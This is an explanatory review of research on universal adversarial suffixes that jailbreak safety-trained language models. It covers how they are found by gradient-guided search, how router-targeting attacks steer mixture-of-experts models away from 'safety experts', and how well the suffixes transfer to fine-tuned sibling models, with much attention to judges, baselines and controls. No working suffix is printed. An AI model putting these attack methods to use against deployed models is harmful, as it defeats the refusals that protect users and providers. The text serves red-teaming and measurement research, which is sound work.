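# Transfer of universal adversarial suffixes between sibling language models, and why it happens

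## What are universal suffixes and sibling models, and how is transfer measured?

A universal adversarial suffix is a short string that, when appended to many different harmful requests, makes a safety-trained language model comply where it would have refused. The string usually looks like gibberish. A suffix found on one model often keeps part of its effect when used unchanged on a close relative, such as a version of the same model adapted for writing code. Measuring how much of the effect survives requires care because "relative" covers several different relationships, and two ways of scoring the same answers can give results that differ by a factor of two or more.

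### Refusals, jailbreaks and suffixes

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including instructions for fraud. The developers then give it safety training, which uses examples of good answers and comparisons between better and worse ones, so that it refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is any input that gets a harmful answer out of a model that would have refused the plain request.

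An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens added after a harmful request to jailbreak a model, leaving the request unchanged. An automatic search finds the suffix, whereas people write many other jailbreaks by hand, as role-plays or fictional framings.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding a single, barely visible pattern to natural images makes an image classifier mislabel most of them, and that the same pattern works well on other networks. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found short phrases that pushed a text model towards a chosen wrong output whatever the input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) recounts that one word in front of a negative review could make a sentiment classifier label it positive. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*,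 then applied the approach to safety-trained chat models. Their search proposes token replacements using the source model's gradients, which indicate how each token affects the output, and keeps those that make compliance more likely.

A suffix is universal if it works on many requests. This is easy to confuse with transfer, which means that the same suffix works on many models.

Zou and colleagues measured universality and transfer separately. For universality, they built one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on the same model with 100 requests not used in the search. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion weights, and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. For transfer, they tested suffixes built on Vicuna models against commercial systems whose weights they had never seen. Over 388 requests, the better of two suffixes raised the share of harmful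 answers from 1.8% to 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 34.5% on GPT-4, but left it at zero on Claude 2. A suffix that works across many requests on several models can therefore still fail on another model. Universality and transfer can also diverge during the search. In one run, success on other models rose at first and then fell as the search continued, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign of possible overfitting to the source models.

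A string can also transfer without being universal. A researcher can search for a separate string for each request and then try each one on a second model. Some of the evidence on sibling models comes from tests of this kind.

### What counts as a sibling

The source model is the model used to find the suffix, and the target model is the model the suffix is then tested on. If there is no further search on the target, the test measures zero-shot transfer. A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights from which further training can start, so different language models can descend from the same checkpoint.

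The most direct relationship is between a source model and a target fine-tuned from it, as when somebody downloads a finished model and trains it further for their own task. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this case. The paper calls the source "pretrained", which can mislead because the released models it used had already gone through safety training.

Two models post-trained separately from the same checkpoint are siblings in the everyday sense. For example, a developer might turn one pretrained checkpoint into a chat model and, in a separate run, into a model for long step-by-step reasoning. Both models start from the same weights, and neither descends from the other.

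Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B are different sizes in one product line. They share a general design and a training recipe, but their weight matrices have different shapes, so the larger model did not start as a copy of the smaller one. A suffix may well transfer between them, but inherited weights cannot be the reason. Zou and colleagues report that suffixes built on Vicuna-7B alone nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models.

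Finally, distillation means training one model on another's answers, so the student and teacher models share behaviour but not weights. Vicuna is again the standard example, since its makers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be why their suffixes worked so much better against GPT models than against Claude.

In the strict sense, sibling models are those whose weights descend from the same checkpoint. They include fine-tuned variants and separate post-trainings of one checkpoint, but not distilled models or different-sized models in the same family. A company's model names don't reliably show which models are siblings.

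How the adapter trains the new model matters as well. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt x and a model answer y, and adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average of

−Σₖ log p_θ(yₖ | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁),

which amounts to making each token of the example answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the examples are all about tax law, nothing in this objective rewards the model for keeping its refusals, and nothing directly removes them either.

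Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers use both methods for safety training and to make a model more pleasant to talk to, so preference tuning may have reinforced a sibling's refusals or only changed its conversational style.

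Either sort of training can update all the weights or only a few. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to update only a few. It freezes an original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in W, which is less than 1%. A LoRA variant keeps all of its parent's weights, but it doesn't necessarily behave almost like its parent, because a small change in the weights can alter refusals a good deal.

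Open checkpoints make these family relations a practical problem. The gradient-guided search needs the source model's weights, and outsiders normally can't access the weights of a company's product. If the product descends from a checkpoint that anyone can download, an outsider can run the search on the parent. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which open model the product came from and never queries the product while preparing the attack. In *RouteHijack*, Xu and Belguith (2026) describe a similar setting, in which the attacker first has full access to an open relative and can then only send text to the target. To argue that this setting is common, they cite industry reports that 63% of organisations use open-source AI models, and point to OpenRouter, a platform offering more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Those figures cover open models of all kinds, and don't measure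 how many products are fine-tuned siblings of a downloadable model or how many attackers could identify the parent.

### Dense models, mixture-of-experts models and the router

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of its layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model have far more weights without a proportional increase in computation per token.

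A small layer called the router makes the selection. Xu and Belguith set out the usual form. Let x be the token's activation at that layer, a list of d numbers, and let W be the router's matrix, with one row for each of the N experts. The router computes

G(x) = softmax(Wx),

where Wx gives each expert a raw score and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer then selects the k experts with the highest values, runs only those, and adds up their outputs with weights taken from G(x). Some designs add shared experts, which every token passes through, or group the experts to spread the load.

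Because of the top-k step, a small change in x can abruptly change which experts are selected. Suppose a layer has eight experts and k = 2, and the three highest values are 0.40, 0.21 and 0.20. A slight change in x can lift the third expert above the second and so replace it. Added text can change x, because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the selection depends only on Wx. Two siblings will therefore send a token to the same experts whenever their router matrices and their activations have stayed close enough.

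In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a safety expert is an expert that the router selects more often when the model refuses than when it complies. Xu and Belguith designed a suffix to steer tokens away from these experts, and they report that it raised average attack success from 27.7% to 61.2% on five MoE siblings. Dense models have no router, so researchers look instead at a refusal direction, which is a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ.

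### Counting successes on two models

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. The baseline ASR is measured on the same model and requests without the suffix. The rise is the ASR with the suffix minus the baseline, in percentage points.

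None of these numbers connects the two models request by request. The transfer success rate does. Tan and colleagues define the TSR as the share of attack prompts that succeed on both the source and the target:

TSR = (number of attack prompts that succeed on both models) ÷ (number of attack prompts).

Dividing the TSR by the ASR on the source gives the conditional transfer, the share of attack prompts successful on the source that also worked on the target.

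A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A researcher tests one suffix on 100 harmful requests. With the suffix, 70 requests succeed on the source model. On the target model, 20 succeed without the suffix and 55 with it. With the suffix, 45 requests succeed on both models.

| With the suffix | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on source | 45 | 25 | 70 |
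| Fails on source | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The same result could be reported as an ASR of 55% on the target, a rise of 55 − 20 = 35 percentage points, a TSR of 45%, or a conditional transfer of 45 ÷ 70 ≈ 64%.

The rise is the only one of the four that accounts for the baseline. Of the 45 shared successes, as many as 20 could be requests that the target would have answered anyway, in which case the suffix caused only 25. A useless suffix would still produce a positive TSR on a target with weak refusals. But the rise is a net figure, so it can understate how many refusals the suffix turned into harmful answers. If the suffix garbled five answers that had been harmful without it, it must have turned 40 refusals into harmful answers to produce a rise of 35.

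Some overlap would occur by chance. If success on the source were unrelated to success on the target, we would expect 70% of the target's 55 successes, or about 38, to be among the source's successes. The table has 45, so the same requests do tend to succeed on both models here, but only modestly more often than chance would predict. The 64% figure alone doesn't show this.

All of these rates also depend on how many attempts each request gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an ASR measures the share of requests for which the attacker reached the goal, and that researchers can make the goal easier to reach by letting the model answer each request more times. If each answer is independently harmful with probability p, at least one of K answers is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, the chance of at least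 one harmful answer in 90 attempts is about 60%.

In practice the effect is large. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and gave them to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model, using single answers and a somewhat different judge. A suffix and its baseline should therefore be compared over the same number of attempts, and trying a different suffix counts as another attempt. Zou and colleagues report 86.6% on GPT-3.5 when they count a request as successful if any one of several suffixes works. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker can do, but not of how often a single suffix transfers.

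A high baseline can also mean that the requests were never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the same 160 requests included questions about dating apps and how adult websites charge subscribers, which no provider's policy would plausibly forbid a model to answer. Requests like these will appear to transfer between any two models.

### What the judge does to the number

Early work on suffixes often judged answers by string matching, counting an answer as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. This method takes little compute, but it also counts nonsense, evasions and off-topic answers as successes.

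Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, put a size on the error. They wrote and collected 313 forbidden requests and built a judge, StrongREJECT, in which a language model scores an answer by

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5 before rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse, with a 4 for specificity (0.75 after rescaling) and a 3 for convincingness (0.5), gets 0.625. A refusal gets zero, and so does a compliant answer that is vague and implausible throughout. They then compared several judges with human scores for 1,361 answers. On the scale from 0 to 1, string matching came out 0.484 too high on average and the StrongREJECT rubric 0.012 too high. Souly and colleagues also noticed that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make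 it less capable, so that many of the apparent successes were useless to an attacker.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap with suffixes (GCG is the 2023 search method). On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a list of refusal phrases gave an ASR of 93.3%, while GPT-4o as judge gave 62.6%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the phrase list failed almost completely because that model rarely uses the standard apologies in its reasoning text. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of its answers harmful. The same problem could distort comparisons between siblings, because fine-tuning often changes how a model phrases things, and a phrase list can count a refusal in new wording as compliance.

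The choice of judge affects the rise over plain requests even more than it affects the raw rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks, including GCG, on three open models with 50 requests each. They scored the answers by keywords and by a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. They also report results for the plain requests, so the rise can be calculated.

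| Model | Keywords: without → with suffix | Rise | StrongREJECT-style: without → with suffix | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0% → 34% | 34 points | 0% → 18% | 18 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% → 90% | 60 points | 24% → 34% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% → 74% | 66 points | 0% → 28% | 28 points |

The attack looks nearly twice as effective on Vicuna as on Llama 2 when judged by keywords, but less effective on Vicuna when scored by the stricter judge. With 50 requests, a ten-point difference is only five requests, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, so this reversal is not a sound basis for a theory. It does show that the choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to the suffix in the same experiment. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) goes further and concludes that the reported ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

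Even a good language-model judge does not remove all measurement error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four published judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models, under plain requests and several attacks, and finds that the judges are on average barely better than chance. The selection of answers explains some of this result. The human labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals and left the contested cases. Some of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of "harmful". The labels record whether the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice, whereas StrongREJECT measures whether the content is useful.

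For siblings, the more telling result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is that accuracy varied with the model under attack. On plain requests, one and the same judge agreed with the human labels 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. Chouldechova and colleagues show what such differences do to a comparison. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. On average the reported figure will then be

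ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

They give the example of two models that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one model, the reported ASR is 46%. If it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the other, the reported ASR is 60%. The reported ASRs differ by 14 points even though the models are equally vulnerable.

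Comparing a model with itself, with and without the suffix, removes part of the problem. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured rise equals the true rise times (TPR − FPR), so it understates the true rise. With either of those two judges, a true rise of 35 points would show up as 21. But a gibberish suffix can also make the answers stranger, which changes the error rates. Researchers can address this by checking a sample of answers by hand for each target model, with and without the suffix. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses such labels to calculate the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and multiplies the ASR by it. This removes the false alarms but still leaves out the harmful answers the judge missed.

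### The controls a convincing study needs

If a suffix from the source makes the sibling give more harmful answers, several explanations other than inheritance are possible, and each needs its own control.

The run without a suffix gives the baseline needed to interpret any transfer figure. A random suffix of the same length tests whether any junk after the request would have had the same effect, since odd text alone might disturb a refusal. A suffix optimised with the same effort on a model from an unrelated family tests whether kinship matters. Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer between models with no common checkpoint, so a higher attack success rate on a sibling could be ordinary transfer. A suffix optimised directly on the target shows how much a suffix can raise the success rate there. If even this direct search achieves little, a failed transfer may only mean that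 the target is hard to attack.

In the invented example above, the target's rate was 20% without the suffix and 55% with it. Suppose a random suffix gives 24%, a suffix from an unrelated family 32%, and one optimized directly on the target 80%. Of the 35-point rise, any junk string would produce 4 points and any decent suffix another 8, which leaves 23 that seem to depend on the family relation. The transferred suffix also achieves 35 of the 60 points that a direct search can get. If the unrelated suffix had given 53%, the rise would still be 35 points, but there would be almost no evidence of inheritance.

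The subtraction is only meaningful if the suffixes being compared work about equally well on their own source models. A suffix from an unrelated model that barely works on that model is a weak baseline, so the results should include its ASR there. Suffixes from the same search also vary in how well they transfer, so one suffix per condition is too few to distinguish a difference between model families from chance.

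The studies differ in which of these controls they include. Zou and colleagues tested the requests without a suffix and with a handwritten instruction to begin the reply agreeably, which alone raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1%. Tan and colleagues, in *One Leak Away*, made attack prompts on several open models and tried them all on fine-tuned variants of each. Prompts made on a variant's own parent model transferred better than prompts made on the other models. This comparison comes closest to testing whether fine-tuned models inherit their parents' vulnerabilities.

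## How much does a suffix raise attack success on mixture-of-experts siblings?

Xu and Belguith report that adversarial suffixes raised average attack success on five mixture-of-experts siblings from 27.7% to 61.2%. Increases for individual models ranged from 7 to 65 percentage points. One model already answered almost nine in ten harmful requests without a suffix. Without that model, the average rises from 12.4% to 52.6%. The effect is large either way, but it is much less clear how much of it is due to the models being related, because the experiment has few controls and at least one sibling does not descend from the model its suffix came from.

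### The five pairs

For each family, Xu and Belguith searched for one suffix on a source model, then appended it unchanged to harmful requests to another model in the family. They took the requests from StrongREJECT's collection of 313 but did not use its rubric. They classified the answers mainly with Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and used a second classifier and human checkers for ambiguous cases and false positives. Each answer is therefore scored as either a success or a failure, so a vague harmful answer can count as much as a detailed one.

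In the model names below, "30B-A3B" means 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The last column gives the result for a universal suffix on the source model.

| Source of the suffix | Sibling | Without suffix | With suffix | Rise (points) | With suffix, on the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (reasoning) | 6.4% | 57.5% | 51.1 | 70.6% |
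| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 (reasoning) | 0.6% | 27.8% | 27.2 | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | notux-8x7b-v1 (human preference) | 23.9% | 41.7% | 17.8 | 75.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE chat model | Qwen1.5-MOE-sft-nemotron-code (code) | 88.9% | 95.9% | 7.0 | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE chat model | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Wikihow (general knowledge) | 18.5% | 83.3% | 64.8 | 87.2% |
| Average of all five | | 27.7% | 61.2% | 33.6 | |
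| Average without the code variant | | 12.4% | 52.6% | 40.2 | |

The code variant shows the smallest rise, but it had little room for one. Out of 313 requests, about 35 got no harmful answer without the suffix and about 13 got none with it, a drop of more than half. The success rate with the suffix is higher on this sibling (95.9%) than on the source model (87.2%), but nearly all of the sibling's successes needed no suffix. Including the code variant also raises the average success rates both with and without the suffix, while shrinking the gap between them.

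For the other four siblings, comparing rises in attack success makes more sense than comparing raw rates. The Qwen3 source model gave no harmful answers to plain requests, so its rise was the full 70.6 points. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct started at 14.6% and the Qwen1.5 chat model at 4.2%, so their rises were 60.5 and 83.0 points. The Wikihow variant's rise was 78% of its source's, compared with 72% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 39% for the Thinking variant and 29% for notux.

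Xu and Belguith attribute the Thinking model's low baseline to stronger alignment of its step-by-step reasoning. But the source model had an even lower baseline, 0.0%, and the suffix succeeded on it two and a half times as often as on the Thinking model. How a model responds to plain requests is evidently a poor guide to how well it withstands this attack. The Thinking figure is also harder to interpret because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and judging the reasoning as well as the answer may give a different verdict from judging the answer alone. The paper's description of the judging does not distinguish between the two.

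The number of requests is large enough for most of these comparisons. With 313 requests, sampling error on a rate near 50% is about 5.5 points either way, which cannot account for a rise of 18 points or more. (Some of the rates, such as 41.7% and 88.9%, do not correspond to a whole number of requests out of 313, so the number of scored answers may have varied a little.)

Luck in the search is a bigger worry. The five results appear to rest on three suffixes, one per source model. Running the search on Mixtral again might produce a suffix that works just as well there but transfers to notux twice as well, or not at all.

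### Which models descend from which

Siblings in the strict sense share a checkpoint, so the Wikihow variant's starting point affects how to read the table. MaziyarPanahi's model card, *models/Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Wikihow*, gives that starting point as Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. The chat model comes from the same pretrained model. The Wikihow variant was trained with rank-32 LoRA in a single pass over machine-written how-to articles. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the pretrained model, describes it as a base language model and advises users to post-train it before they generate text with it.

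The chat model and the Wikihow variant were trained separately from the same checkpoint, and the variant never went through the chat model's safety training. The variant's baseline is 18.5%, against 4.2% for the chat model. This difference can't come from fine-tuning removing the chat model's refusals, because the variant never had them.

This also makes the largest rise in the table the hardest to interpret. The model's card mentions no safety training, yet without the suffix the model gave no harmful answer to 81.5% of the requests. It may have learned to refuse from text in its pretraining data. Or it may have answered many of the requests with a harmless or useless how-to article, which Llama Guard would also classify as safe. In that case, some of the 65-point rise would come from more relevant answers rather than fewer refusals. A count of refusals would help separate the two explanations,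 but Xu and Belguith report only harmful answers for the siblings.

The code variant's parent model is also unclear. Its name indicates supervised fine-tuning on code, and Xu and Belguith list the chat model as its "base model", but they use the same label for the Wikihow variant, where it can only mean the source of the suffix. If the code variant does descend from the chat model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 4.2% to 88.9%. If it descends from the pretrained model, there may have been few refusals to begin with.

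The paper gives the source of the Mixtral suffix as Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in its text but as Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1, the pretrained model, in its table. The text is probably right, because the main experiment uses the Instruct model and the method depends on finding experts that are active during refusals, so a pretrained model would be an odd choice. If the table is right, 75.1% is the wrong figure to compare notux against.

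The sibling, notux, is a version of Mixtral that the company Argilla tuned by direct preference optimisation. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the Instruct model as its parent. But the paper also lists the Qwen1.5 chat model as the parent of the Wikihow variant, so its list does not settle whether notux was tuned from the Instruct model.

The Qwen3 pairs look sound because their matching size and design make a common checkpoint likely. Qwen released Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025 and the two "2507" models that July, so the suffix in the first row moved from a later release to an earlier one, which is unexpected.

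### Weaker refusals as a rival explanation

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without any attack (Qi, Zeng et al., *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). If a sibling has lost some of its refusals this way, almost any change to the prompt might get it to answer a harmful request. A suffix from its parent would then appear to transfer even if the two models shared no specific weakness.

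Subtracting the baseline corrects for requests that the sibling answers without the suffix, but not for requests that it only barely refuses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives a harmful answer whenever an attack's push exceeds the model's resistance to the request. On the source model, resistance is spread evenly from 20 to 120 across the requests, and the suffix has a push of 50. No request succeeds without the suffix, and 30% succeed with it.

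Suppose fine-tuning now lowers every resistance by 20, so that it runs from 0 to 100, and also reduces the suffix's push to 40. Requests still never succeed without the suffix, but 40% succeed with it. The suffix now raises attack success by 40 points instead of 30, even though it is weaker, because the variant is less resistant. The baseline doesn't reveal this lower resistance because it is still zero. A control attack would reveal it, since a random string with a push of 10 would never succeed on the source model but would succeed on 10% of requests to the variant.

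In Xu and Belguith's data, the only plausible parent-and-child comparison for measuring erosion outside the Qwen1.5 family is Mixtral-Instruct and notux, where the baseline rises from 14.6% to 23.9%. Fei and colleagues tested the same two models on a different set of requests and got 8% and 6%. They also tested plain requests on four other pairs in which a developer had adapted a model for Italian, coding or mathematics. None of the four variants gave more harmful answers than its listed parent. The only variant in their study with a clearly higher baseline is the Wikihow one, at 32% against 0% for the chat model, but that is the pair with the wrong parent.

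Fei and colleagues also tested the source models and the variants with several sets of handwritten jailbreaks, which are a harder test than plain requests. On the set they call Jailbroken, a version of DeepSeek-MoE trained on maths problems gave harmful answers to 46% of requests, compared with 20% for its parent. Both models had a baseline of 10%. This result is consistent with hidden erosion. Nobody fitted the handwritten prompts to the parent model, so a weakness specific to the parent can't explain why they worked better on the variant.

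However, another handwritten attack, FFA, succeeded slightly less often on the same maths variant (90%) than on its parent (98%). On Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model, the Jailbroken prompts succeeded 32% of the time both before and after training on maths problems. Fine-tuning seems to make some models more vulnerable to some attacks, and much of this will not show up in a baseline of plain requests.

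That makes the missing controls in Xu and Belguith's sibling table more important. The table includes a run without a suffix, but none with a random suffix or a suffix optimised directly on each sibling. The 27.8% attack success rate on the Thinking model could therefore mean that the suffix lost most of its effect in transfer, or that the Thinking model is hard to attack.

Leaving out a suffix from an unrelated family is harder to excuse. Xu and Belguith had already made universal suffixes for seven mixture-of-experts models, so they could have tried the DeepSeek suffix on Qwen3-30B-A3B without a new search.

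The table also leaves out GCG, the 2023 search method, although Xu and Belguith ran it on the seven source models. Readers therefore can't tell from these five pairs whether a suffix aimed at the router transfers better than an ordinary one. The table also gives only totals for each model, so readers can't compute a transfer success rate from it.

### A second study, with a separate prefix for each request

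Fei and colleagues come closer to providing a comparison. Their attack, Misrouter, also targets the router, steering the request towards experts that are active in harmful answers and away from those active in refusals. It searches for a new prefix for every request, so it doesn't produce a universal suffix. Such a prefix probably transfers to a fine-tuned variant more easily than a string that has to work on hundreds of requests.

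The requests came from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues introduced with the original suffix attack, and the judge was Llama-Guard-3-8B. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which fits a test set of 50 requests, where a difference of two points would be one request.

Each cell in the table below gives the rate on the source model, then on the variant. Fei and colleagues ran the GCG search on the same source models. The last column gives rates for the Misrouter prefix combined with FFA.

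| Source → variant | Plain request | GCG | Misrouter | Misrouter + FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B → ANITA-NEXT-20B (Italian) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 4% | 24% → 10% | 10% → 30% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 → Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (coding) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% | 14% → 14% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct → Phi-3.5-MoE-GSM8K (maths) | 0% → 0% | 44% → 32% | 52% → 48% | 72% → 80% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct → notux-8x7b-v1 (human preference) | 8% → 6% | 18% → 18% | 22% → 22% | 82% → 94% |
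| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat → Wikihow variant (general knowledge) | 0% → 32% | 76% → 74% | 96% → 88% | 80% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat → DeepSeek-MoE-16B-GSM8K (maths) | 10% → 10% | 48% → 46% | 62% → 58% | 100% → 94% |
| Average | 3% → 8% | 31% → 29% | 43% → 38% | 60% → 69% |

On average, Misrouter's success rate fell from 43% on the source models to 38% on the variants. The drop is small partly because plain requests already succeed more often on the Wikihow variant. Compared with plain requests, Misrouter raised the success rate by 40 points on the source models and 30 on the variants, so three quarters of the effect transferred. The Qwen3 pair provides no evidence about transfer, because the attack worked on only one request in fifty on the source model.

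GCG raised attack success by an average of 28 points on the source models and 21 on the variants, so it also kept three quarters of its effect. In this experiment, targeting the router made the attack stronger on the source models and, roughly in proportion, on the variants, but it did not increase the share of the effect that transferred. Fei and colleagues emphasise their tests on public services, where GCG strings failed almost completely and Misrouter did somewhat better. Those services are more distant relatives of the source models, and Misrouter's transfer advantage there did not appear on the fine-tuned variants. With six pairs and about fifty requests each, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the methods.

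For some models, the much higher success rates in the last column have little to do with transfer. FFA alone, which uses nothing from the source model, succeeded on 98% of requests with the Wikihow variant, 90% with the DeepSeek maths variant and 88% with notux. Adding the prefix raised these rates by between 2 and 6 percentage points. On the maths version of Phi-3.5-MoE, by contrast, FFA alone succeeded on 0% of requests, the prefix alone on 48%, and the two together on 80%. On the Italian version of GPT-OSS-20B, the prefix raised FFA's success rate from 6% to 30%, or from three successes to fifteen in a set of fifty requests, which Fei and colleagues describe as a fivefold improvement.

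Both studies test two of the same model pairs, but with different attacks and requests. Attack success on the Wikihow variant rose by fairly similar amounts, 65 points in Xu and Belguith's test and 56 in Fei and colleagues'. The rises on notux were also close, at 18 and 16 points, but they support opposite conclusions about transfer. Xu and Belguith's suffix had worked on 75.1% of requests with the source model, so it lost most of its effect on notux. Misrouter reached only 22% on both the source and notux, so it lost none. Perhaps both attacks exploit a weakness that the two models share, while the stronger suffix also relies on something that preference tuning changed. The difference in requests could also explain the pattern.

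The studies' results differ more sharply on the source models, which is a reason not to treat one as a replication of the other. On StrongREJECT requests, Xu and Belguith report 70.6% attack success for their universal suffix on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, while Fei and colleagues report 5.0% for a prefix tailored to each request. Even with GCG, Xu and Belguith report 21.1% on the Qwen1.5 chat model and Fei and colleagues report 63.3%. Xu and Belguith used one GCG suffix for many requests, which may account for part of that gap. It can't account for the gap on Mixtral, where their GCG figure is higher, at 32.3% against 10.0%. The results evidently depend heavily on details of the search and the test set, and a rise of 50 points in one laboratory's setup may be quite different in another's.

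Fei and colleagues also omit most of the controls that would isolate the effect of kinship. They did not test the variants with a prefix from an unrelated model, a random prefix, or a prefix optimised on the variant itself. Their handwritten attacks, however, help to show when a variant has become easier to jailbreak in general, which cannot be determined from Xu and Belguith's table.

### The age of the models

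All the sibling results are for models released before 2026. Mixtral dates from 2023, and Qwen1.5-MoE, DeepSeek-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE from 2024. The newest source models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and GPT-OSS-20B, came out in the summer of 2025. Xu and Belguith also tested two open models released in February and March 2026, but they transferred the suffix from text to images rather than between siblings. Both models are from the Qwen3.5 series, which accepts images as well as text. The attack raised the success rate from 0% to 35.3% on one and 31.7% on the other. Neither study tests a suffix from a 2026 mixture-of-experts model on one of its fine-tuned descendants.

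## Do fine-tuned variants of dense models inherit the weakness?

Fine-tuned variants of dense models inherit part of the weakness. Tan and colleagues made adversarial suffixes on eight released chat models and tried them on variants fine-tuned from each. Averaged over each parent's variants, the transfer success rate (TSR) ranged from 9.4% to 39.6%. When they made the suffixes on the variants themselves, the range was 29.6% to 70.2%. Suffixes from a variant's own parent also did better than suffixes from other models, but the advantage varied widely between families and almost disappeared in one.

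### Forty variants with known parents

Tan and colleagues trained the variants themselves, so the parent of each one is known. The parents are safety-trained chat models with between 7 and 13 billion weights: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Baichuan2. The newest dates from 2024.

They fine-tuned each parent separately on five datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, CodeAlpaca and CodeEvol contain programming tasks, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. The training updated all the weights but was light, with one pass over 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a low learning rate. Without an attack, every parent and variant gave harmful answers to almost none of the AdvBench requests, and the two Llama 2 parents gave none.

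The main test used a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests. It therefore measures whether a variant inherits its parent's weaknesses, but doesn't show that a single suffix would work across many requests. In the parent-to-variant test, the suffix search used nothing from the variants.

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are for suffixes made on the parent, and the last is for suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together. "Share kept" is the conditional transfer. Figures for variants are averages over each parent's five variants.

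| Parent | From parent: success on parent | From parent: TSR on variants | Share kept | Made on the variant itself | From Llama 2 7B + Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47% | 25.0% | 53% | 48.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28% | 11.6% | 41% | 27.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68% | 24.2% | 36% | 70.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 63% | 25.2% | 40% | 64.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 56% | 17.0% | 30% | 57.0% | 10.8% |
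| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63% | 31.0% | 49% | 62.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 41% | 16.2% | 40% | 41.8% | 10.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 70% | 40.8% | 58% | 68.6% | 21.4% |
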